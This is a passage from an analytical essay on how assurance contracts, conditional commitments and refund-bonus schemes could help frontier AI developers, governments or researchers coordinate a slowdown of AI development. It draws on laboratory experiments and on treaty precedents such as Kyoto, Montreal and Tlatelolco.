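Bagnoli and Lipman also show why restraint that comes in degrees is harder to arrange. Suppose two neighbors can build one streetlight for 1 or two for 2.3. Each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7, so they should build both. But then at least one neighbor must pay more than 1, and that neighbor could save 1 by giving up only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them. The remedy is to collect money for one light at a time and stop as soon as a round falls short. Developers could likewise agree on a short delay first and a longer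 one later, with each step requiring everyone's agreement. However, the proof for several lights needs stricter assumptions about how the players reason than the proof for one.

These results depend heavily on what the parties know. Bagnoli and Lipman assume that all of them know how much each values the good. If they don't, a person may offer too little, hoping others will cover the rest. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* finds that when people don't know what the good will cost, they often provide too little of it in every equilibrium. In some cases even slight uncertainty has this effect. An assurance contract can state how many signatures it needs, but nobody knows how many developers must hold back before the danger falls.

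### When groups choose their own threshold

McEvoy and colleagues tested their theory on 72 people in groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, the group first voted on how many people had to join an agreement for it to take effect. For 60 seconds, they could see one another's votes and change their own, and then the most popular number won. Each person then had 60 seconds to join or refuse. They could see how many others had joined, so they knew when the agreement depended on them. If enough people joined, the software made everyone who had joined contribute.

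In half of the groups, everyone's contribution was useful, so the best agreement included all six members. In 61 percent of votes, members chose a minimum of six, and groups adopted that minimum in 86 of 120 rounds. All six joined in 82 of those 86 rounds, or 95 percent. Overall, the subjects earned 87.5 percent of the most they could have earned. McEvoy and colleagues compare this with 22 to 60.5 percent in three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum.

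The other groups needed only three contributions, and any beyond that added nothing. Selfish players should have chosen a threshold of three and met it. The groups chose that threshold in 59 of 120 rounds but met it in only 28 of those, and their earnings fell to 68.7 percent of the maximum. They chose a threshold of six in another 31 rounds, although half of those contributions would be wasted, and met it in 22.

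Many of the failures were deliberate. In the version where everyone had the same payoffs, a pivotal member earned 13.5 by joining a three-person agreement and 10 by refusing, but each of the three outsiders would earn 23.5 if the agreement formed. Of the 31 failures with a threshold of three, 18 happened because someone who had voted for that threshold refused to join. McEvoy and colleagues explain this as a dislike of inequality. Such a person wants others to form the agreement but would rather have no agreement than be a member while others free-ride.

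Executives who answer to shareholders may care less about fairness than these subjects did, but they do care about their position relative to rivals. A developer left outside the contract can gain ground on all the signatories, so executives could be at least as reluctant as the subjects were to join a partial agreement.

The order of decisions matters too. McEvoy's *Not It* found that people opted out of a partial agreement more quickly when free-riding paid more. A developer that announced early and publicly that it would never sign might also be trying to free-ride. If the threshold allows for one absentee, its rivals would have to decide whether to sign without it, and they couldn't easily tell whether its refusal was real or tactical.

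Differences between the participants were less of an obstacle. In half the sessions, each useful contribution was worth 5 to some members and 4 to others. Those groups did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI developers probably differ much more than that in how much danger they see.

### Letting each developer name its own number

An assurance contract needs someone to choose a single threshold for everyone. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) instead describes a mechanism in which each participant states how many must contribute before it will too. The mechanism then selects the largest group whose members' conditions are all met.

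Suppose developer A will hold back if one other does, B and C will if two others do, and D will only if all three others do. All four conditions can be met at once, so all four must hold back. If D refuses altogether, the other three conditions are still met, and A, B and C must hold back. But if D refuses and C also requires three others, C is not bound. That leaves B with only A, so B is not bound either, and A then has no one else, so nobody has to hold back.

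Many outcomes are equilibria here too, including one in which everybody refuses. Reischmann and Oechssler therefore look at what happens when people use the mechanism repeatedly. They assume that participants avoid offers that could leave them contributing and worse off than they are now. For example, if all four developers hold back and each requires three others, none would lower its demand to two, because a rival could then leave and the developer that lowered its demand would get 5 instead of 10.

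Reischmann and Oechssler prove that under these assumptions every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A stable outcome can still include free-riding. In the four-developer game, it is also stable for three developers to hold back, each on the condition that two others do, while the fourth races. This outcome is efficient because the fourth would lose 5 by joining.

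*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports an experiment with 195 people in groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every member had 10 points to keep or put into a group project, and each point in the project paid 0.6 to each member who valued it. Some groups used the conditional mechanism, while in others members chose whether to contribute without conditions. Contributions were significantly higher with conditional offers, mainly in the last ten rounds. This was also true when each member had a 20 percent chance of getting nothing from the project and the others couldn't tell who that was. A developer that sees no danger in racing is in much the same position as a member who gets nothing from the project.

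Developers could also make offers about how much to slow down. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos let participants offer to contribute a certain amount if total contributions reach a level they specify. A developer might offer to delay its next model by six weeks if the four developers' delays add up to at least 24 weeks. Oechssler and colleagues found that almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient when participants knew one another's payoffs.

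*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the idea to parties that promise several things at once and don't know how much the others care. Each party submits two offers, one that preserves the current arrangement and one that proposes something better, so it can suggest more restraint without putting existing restraint at risk. Oechssler proves that repeating this process eventually leads to an efficient outcome, though it may be slow. Laboratory tests have worked with groups of up to 15. A fundraiser for Ukraine raised more than €60,000 using a version in which each person promised a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised as much.

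Four or five frontier developers are well within that range, but they would have far fewer rounds in which to learn. The subjects in Heidelberg played 20 rounds in about an hour and lost little when a round failed. Developers would get one round per model generation, or perhaps one at each regular meeting under the White House Accord. A simple contract with a threshold of four requires less learning, but conditional offers are more useful if nobody knows who is willing to sign.

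### When signatories can break the contract

Conditional offers and assurance contracts both depend on binding promises. The threshold gives developers a reason to sign, but outside a stag hunt it gives them no reason to keep their promise once the contract takes effect. In the four-developer game, a signatory still gains 5 by secretly racing, whether three or all four have signed.

Signatories can go back to racing if they discover a breach, but how well this threat deters cheating depends on how quickly they discover it. Suppose all four developers sign a 12-month contract and the payoffs accrue evenly over the year. A developer that complies gets 10. One that cheats from the first day gets 15 at an annual rate until the others notice, and nothing afterward. Cheating yields more than complying if it stays hidden for more than eight months. With three months left in the contract, it only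 has to stay hidden for more than two, so the threat weakens as the contract nears its end. A developer that could turn a secret head start into a lasting lead would benefit from cheating even if it were discovered sooner.

McEvoy (2008) tested what happened when members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Contributions to the public good fell, partly because a stable agreement then needed more members and partly because many members cheated. Requiring every subject to join raised average contributions significantly. A threshold of four may therefore help even where enforcement is imperfect.

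## Does paying signatories when the deal fails make signing the best choice?

With a threshold of four, a developer loses nothing by signing, but it gains nothing unless all three rivals sign too, so it may not bother if it expects one to refuse. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) proposed a refund bonus, which gives it a reason to sign anyway. The contract's organizer promises to pay everyone who signed if too few others do. Tabarrok called this a dominant assurance contract because, in game theory, a choice is dominant if it is the best one whatever the others do.

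### A bonus of 1

Suppose an outside organizer offers each of the four developers a bonus of 1. As before, somebody enforces the contract once it takes effect, and non-signatories race.

| Payoff to one developer | No other signs | One other does | Two others do | All three others do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of four, signing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Threshold of four, declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
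| Threshold of three, signing | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Threshold of three, declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

With a threshold of four, signing is now strictly better in every column. A developer doesn't have to guess what its rivals will do, or even assume that they understand the contract. All four sign, so the organizer pays nothing. The offer of payment changes the outcome even though nobody receives the money. Tabarrok compares it to a promise to repay bank depositors in full if there is a run on the bank, which gives depositors who believe it no reason to run.

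With a threshold of three, signing is no longer always the best choice. A developer that expects the other three to sign gets 15 by staying out and 10 by joining, and the bonus can't change that because it is paid only when the contract fails. The bonus does remove the equilibrium in which nobody signs, since a developer that expected everyone else to decline could collect 1 by signing. In the stable outcomes that remain, three developers sign and the fourth free-rides.

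The developers may still fail to agree on who gets to be the fourth. If each signs at random with the same probability, a bonus of 1 lowers the contract's chance of failure only from 26 to 24 percent. A bonus of 5 lowers it to about 19 percent.

### What the result depends on

Let N be the number of developers and K the number of signatures the contract needs. Each developer that holds back gives every developer a benefit b and loses c itself, with b smaller than c. If K equals N, signing is dominant as long as Nb exceeds c and the bonus is positive. If K is smaller than N but Kb exceeds c, exactly K developers sign. If Kb is less than c, a contract with only K members would leave each of them worse off, so only K − 1 developers sign and the organizer has to pay each of them the bonus.

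These conditions don't depend on the size of the bonus. Tabarrok notes that it can be tiny, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing. He also describes a special case in which only signatories can enjoy the good, so nobody can free-ride at any threshold. AI safety would benefit non-signatories too, but an agreement could also provide something that only signatories receive. If signatories in the four-developer game also got a benefit worth 6 once the contract took effect, such as priority for government contracts, signing would be dominant again at a threshold of three. A developer that expected all three others to sign would get 16 by signing and 15 by declining.

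All of this assumes that the organizer knows what the deal is worth to each party. Tabarrok also analyzes the case where each person knows only their own valuation. If valuations are spread evenly from zero to some maximum and the group is large, an organizer seeking the highest profit requires about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds only half the time. In another example, where the valuations of 100 people cluster closely around the same average, the best contract requires all 100 signatures and succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. Developers disagree widely about the danger of racing, so they are more like the first group. But an organizer that wanted no profit could ask for less and succeed more often.

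### Laboratory tests

People offered Tabarrok's contract can only accept or refuse it. *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) lets people offer any amount and makes each person's bonus proportional to their offer. People then compete for shares of the bonus, which pushes total offers up to the target.

This version can fail if the bonuses are too large. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) finds that the group always funds the good in equilibrium as long as the total bonus pool is no larger than the good's net value. With a larger pool, someone could lower their offer slightly, make the project fail, and gain more from the bonus than they lost. A similar limit applies to the four developers, who together gain 40 from full restraint. If the bonus were 14, three signatories would collect 42 from a failed contract, enough to pay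 the fourth 10.5 for refusing and keep 10.5 each. All four would then prefer the contract to fail, at the organizer's expense.

In *Enhancing fundraising*, Cason and Zubrickas tested the idea in the laboratory and found that people responded to the bonuses as predicted, with some systematic errors. The bonuses may have been less successful than that suggests. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*, a study of raising money for bird habitat on farms, interprets the same results as showing no significant general improvement over plain refunds, except in some special settings and periods. In its own laboratory tests, which paid a fixed sum to anyone who had offered a minimum amount, bonuses significantly raised the chance of funding the good.

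The clearest numbers come from Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*. Groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, a random figure between 20 and 100, so an average project was worth 600 to the group. Everyone could watch the total rise and add to it at any time. Some projects offered no refund bonus, some paid 20 percent of whatever a student had offered, and some paid 20 percent only on offers from the first minute.

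| Bonus | Campaigns that reached the target | Average shortfall in failed campaigns | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | 0 |
| 20 percent of all offers | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20 percent of early offers only | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both kinds of bonus did significantly better than none, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The early bonus was much cheaper and also reduced waiting. When students could earn the bonus at any time, most campaigns got to the point where one more contribution could complete them, but typically with only ten seconds left, which made last-moment failures more likely. With the early bonus, campaigns typically got to that point after about a minute.

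In smaller tests with fixed payments, the success rate was 50 percent with a bonus of 3 and 63 percent with a bonus of 6. The larger bonus worked better, even though in theory a tiny one is enough to rule out the worst outcomes. One likely reason is that no single student was essential from the start, whereas every developer is essential at a threshold of four. Another is that people sometimes fail to sign by mistake, and a larger reward for signing makes that rarer. When only the first five contributors could earn the bonus of 6, the success rate fell to 48 percent, so an organizer that wants to save money should probably set an early deadline instead of limiting the number of bonuses.

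The newest experiment is also the closest to a threshold of three. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, where Tabarrok writes, summarizes a study by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas of owners deciding whether to sell their assets for a land development or other joint project. The sale goes ahead only if enough owners accept, and those who hold out can earn more than those who sell. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 percent, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often. This improvement is much larger than the two percentage points that a bonus of 1 adds in the developer game, but the payoffs differ, and people rarely randomize as precisely as the theory assumes.

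### Small trials with real money

In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says laboratory studies show that refund bonuses work. Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited and mixed. The farmland study included a pilot with a real hayfield, but too few people took part to support firm conclusions.

Mowzer (2023), in *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem*, found four earlier attempts, only one of which clearly succeeded. It raised $300 from 20 people for a charity that works on voting methods. A campaign for $2,500 in play money missed its target, although the organizer did the promised work anyway. The other two were offers by the writer Arjun Panickssery. In one, Panickssery promised to write a book review if ten people each sent $20, and otherwise to return $25 to each person who paid. Nine people paid, so each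 made $5. In the other, described in *Dominant Assurance Contract Experiment 2 Berkeley House*, Panickssery asked for $700 to host dinners and offered a 25 percent return if the campaign fell short, which it did.

Mowzer then used a dominant assurance contract to fund EnsureDone, a website for such contracts, and raised $2,172.67 against a target of $629. A $1,000 campaign on the site to fund a test of seeding the atmosphere with sulfur soon fell short, and its backers collected the bonus, according to Marginal Revolution's *World’s First Dominant Assurance Contract Platform* (2024).

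Mowzer blames the early failures partly on high prices and poor publicity, and admits that the offers can look like a scam. An organizer dealing with four or five developers wouldn't need publicity, but would still have to find terms that all of them prefer to racing. According to *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts*, this is the hard part, and these contracts are unlikely to raise large sums because it is difficult to identify many people who all value a good above some minimum. A short list of developers makes the search easier, but a contract that needs all of them to sign will fail if even one values the agreement too little.

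### Who would pay companies worth hundreds of billions?

The bonus has to be large relative to a developer's cost of signing, not relative to the developer's value. If that cost is some legal work and a few board meetings, a bonus of a few million dollars would cover it. If the contract takes effect at four signatures, at most three signatories can collect the bonus.

Signing could cost far more if it worried investors. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June, so a fall of 0.1% in its value would be almost $1 billion. But its shares rose when it announced its own delay in November, so this cost may be small or even negative.

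The experiments suggest offering a larger bonus than the theory requires. If a slowdown cost each developer, say, $10 billion, a 20 percent bonus would be $2 billion, and a failed contract could cost the organizer $6 billion. Few foundations could risk that much, but a government could. *Supporting Private Provision* suggests treating the money as a kind of challenge grant, in which a patron backs people who have committed themselves, or as a public subsidy that the government pays only under set conditions.

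Crowdfunders can also fund the bonuses for failed campaigns from the money that successful ones raise. In the 2021 experiment, a fundraiser who asked for about 10 percent more than the project cost would have earned slightly more on average with the early bonus than without any bonus. A restraint pledge brings in no revenue, but the developers could pay the organizer a fee if the contract takes effect. Mowzer proposes a similar arrangement for small projects, in which an investor puts up the bonus money in return for a share of what a successful campaign raises.

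In the four-developer game, the organizer could charge each developer a fee of 1 if the contract took effect. Each developer would then get 9 instead of 10 when everyone signs, and signing would still be dominant. The organizer would collect 4 on success and lose at most 3 on failure, so it would break even with a success rate of about 43 percent. An insurer might accept those odds if it thought the developers' public statements were sincere.

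Instead of paying cash, an organizer could reward signatories by publishing the names of the developers that signed and those that refused, which would cost almost nothing. If Amodei is right that competitors notice why recruits choose a company, the list might be worth something to signatories even if the contract failed. Its value would depend on whether staff and customers cared, and a developer that thought they didn't would have no more reason to sign than it would without a bonus.

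### Signing only to collect

A developer that expects the contract to fail may sign just for the bonus. Tabarrok treats this as the mechanism working as intended. Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021) explains that someone who thinks others won't contribute wants to contribute to earn the bonus. Since everyone has the same incentive, their contributions add up and the project succeeds. In Marginal Revolution's *Towards a Platform for Dominant Assurance Contracts* (2023), Tabarrok publicized Mowzer's fundraiser and invited readers who thought nobody would support it to donate and make some money.

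Paying signatories when the deal fails does little harm if all of them would benefit from its success. It becomes a problem when a developer that would lose from the deal signs because it expects someone else to refuse. For example, the developer that sees less danger than the others would get −2 if all four signed. With a bonus of 1, it expects to gain by signing if it thinks the chance that all three others will sign is below one in three. If they do all sign, it is bound by the agreement and has a reason to cheat, unless a deposit makes cheating more expensive than complying.

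If one of the four developers has already said publicly that it will never sign, the other three can sign and collect the bonus without any risk of having to slow down. Panickssery suspected that some of his nine backers were similarly betting on failure. An organizer should therefore ask all the developers whether they would consider signing before offering a bonus, and drop the bonus or change the contract if one of them rules it out.

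Commenters on Mowzer's essay predicted that professional traders would look for campaigns likely to fail and fund them halfway, collecting the bonus with little risk that the campaigns would succeed. A contract among named frontier developers avoids this problem because nobody else can sign. The commenters also pointed out that an organizer might secretly contribute to its own campaign to avoid a large payout. The organizer of a restraint pledge would be similarly tempted to weaken the terms on the last day so that the final developer signs and no bonus is owed. Fixing the terms before anyone signs and putting the bonus money in escrow would help.

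A company that profits from the race could also try to make the deal fail. A chipmaker, for example, sells more when every developer is in a hurry. At a threshold of four, it would need to pay only one developer to refuse, which would cost a little over 10 in the game. A bonus of 1 for signatories offers no protection, because the bribed developer would give up the benefits of full restraint with or without the bonus. With a threshold of three, the chipmaker would have to pay at least two developers, which is a reason to accept some free-riding.

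### When the leader would lose by signing

A leading developer may have much more to lose than its rivals. Suppose the leader loses 25 by holding back, while the others still lose 10. If all four sign, the leader gets 20 − 25, or −5, and each of the others gets 10. The leader refuses, the other three collect their bonuses, and the race continues. Raising the bonus makes no difference, because once the others have signed, the leader gets −5 by signing and 0 by declining.

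A payment on success could work, since the leader's signature is worth 30 in total to the other three. If each of them paid the leader 2, the leader would get 1 and the others would get 8 each. But if the leader lost 60 by holding back, it would need a payment of more than 40, which is more than the others would pay. They would do better with a contract among the three of them. In practice, a leader could also exaggerate its losses to get a larger payment.

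Another approach is to make the hold-out pay the bonuses. If any developer that refused had to pay 2 to each signatory, a leader facing three signatures would lose 6 by refusing and 5 by signing, so it would sign. The scheme would also need no outside funder. But nobody can charge a company for declining a contract unless the company has agreed to the charge or the law requires it. Developers could agree in advance, each putting up 6 before the terms of the restraint pledge were final. A company that expected to be the leader would have little reason to join, but one unsure of its future position might join.

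A developer could also make the offer alone, by promising to pay its rivals if they all signed and it did not. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) found that crowdfunders with strong projects are more likely to offer refund bonuses, because they are less likely to have to pay them, and that investors can treat the offer as a sign of quality. A developer's promise would be informative for a similar reason, because a company that meant to sign would pay nothing, while one that was bluffing would have to pay its rivals or slow down.

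## Who has to sign, and how many?

The four-developer game has a fixed list of players. A real contract would need a list too, and nobody has agreed on one. Developers left off the list can keep racing, but if the contract requires a particular developer's signature, that developer can block it by refusing to sign.

### The field in late 2026

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI) as the four biggest AI labs. Meta is an obvious fifth. Among Chinese developers, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) singles out DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. Zhipu AI belongs on a longer list because it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

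| Developer | Country | Position on pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Offered in June to slow down if rivals did; delayed its next model in November |
| OpenAI | United States | Altman agreed in September that developers need to pace the frontier |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Hassabis called Amodei's direction correct but said the details need work |
| xAI | United States | Musk wrote that Amodei was right |
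| Meta | United States | Signed the White House Accord, which contains no duty to slow down |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance | China | Berkowitz saw no similar change of heart in China in September |

The American companies' best models are close in capability. In May a commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a pledge by individual researchers, compared their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. OpenAI's best model scored 160, Meta's 155 and xAI's 154. The commenter put the leaders' rate of improvement at 13.6 points a year, so a gap of 5 or 6 points equals four or five months of progress. These scores are for released models, and a company may have a better one it hasn't released.

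Estimates of the American lead over China are not much larger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around six months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a study for the research organization Forethought, puts the lead in research and development at a few months.

Open-weight models complicate any list of signatories. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model or train it further. DeepSeek and Alibaba have released the weights of many of their models. As the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out, developers have very little control over how others use open models. Developers also can't recall weights they have released, so a contract could restrict only future releases. If one open-weight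 developer stayed outside the contract and kept pace with the most capable models, many companies that were never invited to sign would have a strong model to start from, though they would still need a great deal of computing power to train a better one.

### How long until an outsider takes the lead?

Suppose a group of signatories is L months ahead of the nearest outsider and slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, while the outsider carries on as before. The outsider catches up after L/(1 − s) months. With a lead of six months, that takes 12 months if the signatories work at half speed and six months if they stop completely.

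In both cases, AI is six months less advanced at that point than it would have been without the agreement. Whether signatories use up their lead quickly or slowly, they gain only as much time as the length of that lead. If they keep holding back after it is gone, the outsider takes the lead and sets the pace.

A larger group has a longer lead over whoever remains outside it.

| Who holds back | Nearest outsiders | Estimated lead |
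|---|---|---|
| The leading labs that the commenter trusts | Meta, xAI or DeepSeek | 2 to 5 months |
| All American developers | A Chinese developer | About 6 months |
| The United States and China | A developer in another country | Probably a couple of years |

The first estimate is the commenter's, and the other two come from Scher and colleagues. All three are rough estimates of how long an outsider would need to reach the present frontier. After that, the outsider might slow down because it would no longer have a leader to copy. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how far the present frontier is from superintelligence.

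The number of signatures needed therefore depends on how long a delay the signatories want. Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks, and a delay that short needs no other signatory. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, but on these figures American developers could not gain that much time by themselves without losing the lead. He acknowledges this limit in the passage that Berkowitz quotes, writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security.

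### Can the democracies start alone?

Parrack argues that the few months' lead matters less than computing power, or compute. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that the American lab might still be 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable models. By that estimate, it could cut its speed by almost half without falling behind, for as long as its compute advantage lasted.

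Parrack adds that pacing may lose less time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. But the argument depends on American labs keeping their work secret. China could wipe out the lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, copying research secrets or training its own models on the outputs of American ones. Parrack thinks the labs are not on course to withstand a state's spies, and suggests using some of the time gained by pacing to improve their security.

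In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland objects that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

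Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build safe AI. If it takes one or two years, an agreement among the American companies might work without China, provided Parrack is right about compute. If it takes ten, almost any agreement without China will fail. No one can settle that question before negotiations start, which is a reason to begin with a short slowdown among willing companies and to include in the same contract a longer one that takes effect when Chinese developers join.

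Goldstein doubts that China would join, and thinks it has shown interest in AI safeguards largely to weaken the American advantage. He also notes that Anthropic's June discussion of self-improving AI never mentioned China, although it called for labs in several countries to stop together. Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI. In his November essay, Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its limits on chip exports, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

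That is an unattractive offer for a Chinese developer, because it would have to slow down while behind and short of chips. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model of an uneven race, the danger must be much higher for the laggard to join a pause than for the leader to do so. Offering more chips might persuade China to join, but it would also reduce the compute advantage that Parrack relies on to make a slowdown feasible.

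### What treaties have counted

Requiring every developer to sign would solve the problem of outsiders, but each additional required signature makes agreement less likely. Suppose each party is 90 percent likely to sign, independently of the others. A pledge that needs four signatures has a 66 percent chance of success, and one that needs eight has a 43 percent chance. If any six of the eight are enough, the chance rises to 96 percent, though two developers may then be free to race.

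With 44 required signatures, the chance would be about 1 percent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The negotiators chose states that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty since it opened for signature in 1996, but it is still not in force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India had announced its refusal before the text was final and objected to being on the list.

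The negotiators could have dropped India, but then one of the countries most likely to test would have been free to do so while others were bound. Anyone drafting an AI contract would face the same choice about DeepSeek if it had already refused to sign. The treaty has still done some good. Its preparatory organization built most of a worldwide monitoring network without waiting for the last ratifications, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon. AI developers could likewise let evaluators in and build tools for checking compliance before the contract has enough signatures.

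The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No country was named as essential, but after the United States, with 36 percent of those emissions, rejected the protocol in 2001, the rest couldn't reach 55 percent without Russia's 17 percent. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect the following February. A threshold based on shares can thus let a mid-sized participant hold out for concessions once a large one refuses.

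Kyoto also shows that it matters what a threshold counts. The 55 percent threshold excluded developing countries' emissions, so China's growing emissions did not count toward it. China also had no duty to cut them. A threshold based on last year's compute could similarly leave out a developer that was growing fast.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, based its threshold for taking effect partly on the activity it restricted. It needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of those chemicals in 1986. It took effect on January 1, 1989, the earliest date its text allowed. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the protocol, so countries that stayed out lost those export markets. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could postpone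 their cuts for ten years. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

A similar rule for AI might require signatures from developers with two-thirds of the compute used to build frontier models. If that compute is divided between the United States and China in the same 9-to-1 ratio as total compute, American companies could meet the threshold without China. An American company with more than a third of the compute would still have a veto. The grace period and the import ban are harder to copy. Ten years is far too long when the lead is six months, and even a short grace period would let a follower catch up while the leader waited. The closest equivalent to the import ban is denying chips to developers that don't sign, but the United States already restricts sales to China, so signing would bring a Chinese developer no benefit unless the restrictions were relaxed.

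The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, set strict conditions for full entry into force but let each state waive any or all of them and be bound without waiting for the other states. Every state in the region had to ratify the treaty. Outside powers with territory there and all states with nuclear weapons had to ratify additional protocols, and members had to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty took effect in 1969 among the states that had waived these conditions. Brazil ratified in 1968 without a waiver, so it was not bound until it made one in 1994. Cuba was the last state in the region to ratify, in 2002.

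If an AI contract let signatories waive its conditions, Anthropic could accept the common terms immediately while OpenAI waited for Google, and Google for Meta. But most of the states that waived the conditions at Tlatelolco had no nuclear weapons program to give up. Brazil and Argentina, which had the most advanced nuclear programs in the region, stayed out for more than 25 years. The AI developers with the least to lose would probably be bound first too. The waiver would still help, because every signatory would have accepted the same text and rivals could see how much each was prepared to do even if they didn't join.

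### Governments as signatories

A government can bind companies that would never sign a pledge themselves and companies that don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, have drafted an agreement between states. The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first executive council. Other countries would join over time, but the council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly.

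The agreement would ban any training run that used more than about 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². To make this enforceable, monitored facilities would house any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. The agreement is much stricter than the pacing Amodei proposes and could last for decades.

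Scher and colleagues don't expect every other country to sign, but they think two determined superpowers could bring many in with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, or with sanctions and visa bans. The agreement therefore needs only two signatures to begin, though those are probably the hardest to get. The coalition would stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could escalate to disrupting the work. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist and further progress in AI would make their plan less effective.

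Each government would also have to believe the other's promise to slow down. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how a state could make a different promise credible. In the paper, the United States promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it becomes able to. The two promises are connected, because a slowdown that kept the United States ahead would leave China wondering what the Americans meant to do with their lead.

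Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. A penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer and stronger. A sincere promise may also be broken later if a country's leaders are replaced or change their minds.

These difficulties rule out some familiar ways of proving good faith. Spending money up front proves little, because a government that planned to break its word would also pay to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A public promise puts a leader's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. Patell and Guest think a more promising option is a cost that the state recovers only by keeping its word, as with a deposit.

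They also suggest changes to institutions. The president could appoint officials with a record of measured use of force, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. The equivalent for pacing would be a speed limit set by law, which a later president would find harder to drop than the White House Accord. China could also see whether Congress had repealed the law, though not whether anyone was secretly breaking it.

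Patell and Guest think no single measure is likely to be enough, but several together might be. They point out that a rival may not need certainty. If China doubts that AI could give the United States a decisive advantage, or expects to catch up later, a moderate increase in trust might be enough to prevent a conflict. A slowdown probably requires more trust, since each side would be giving up progress every month while relying on the other's promise.

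Lifland's early pause would use up months of lead that the United States could not get back. This would leave the US government less able to betray China later, whatever its intentions, so a pause is more convincing than spending an equivalent amount of money up front, which would prove little.

### Could the researchers sign instead?

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge by individual researchers rather than companies or governments. Each researcher would promise to stop working on making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier laboratory made the same promise. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the laboratories. Researchers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, strike against company policy, or come to work and do only safety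 research. The idea comes partly from synthetic biologists who agreed to stop working toward mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things.

The author would first survey employees to see whether any version of the pledge appealed to them. If one did, a secure website would collect signatures. Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would keep the names secret unless the threshold was met. Meanwhile, it would publish a count for each laboratory without naming the laboratories. Signatories could see when a walkout was near and prepare for it, and they could withdraw if they changed jobs.

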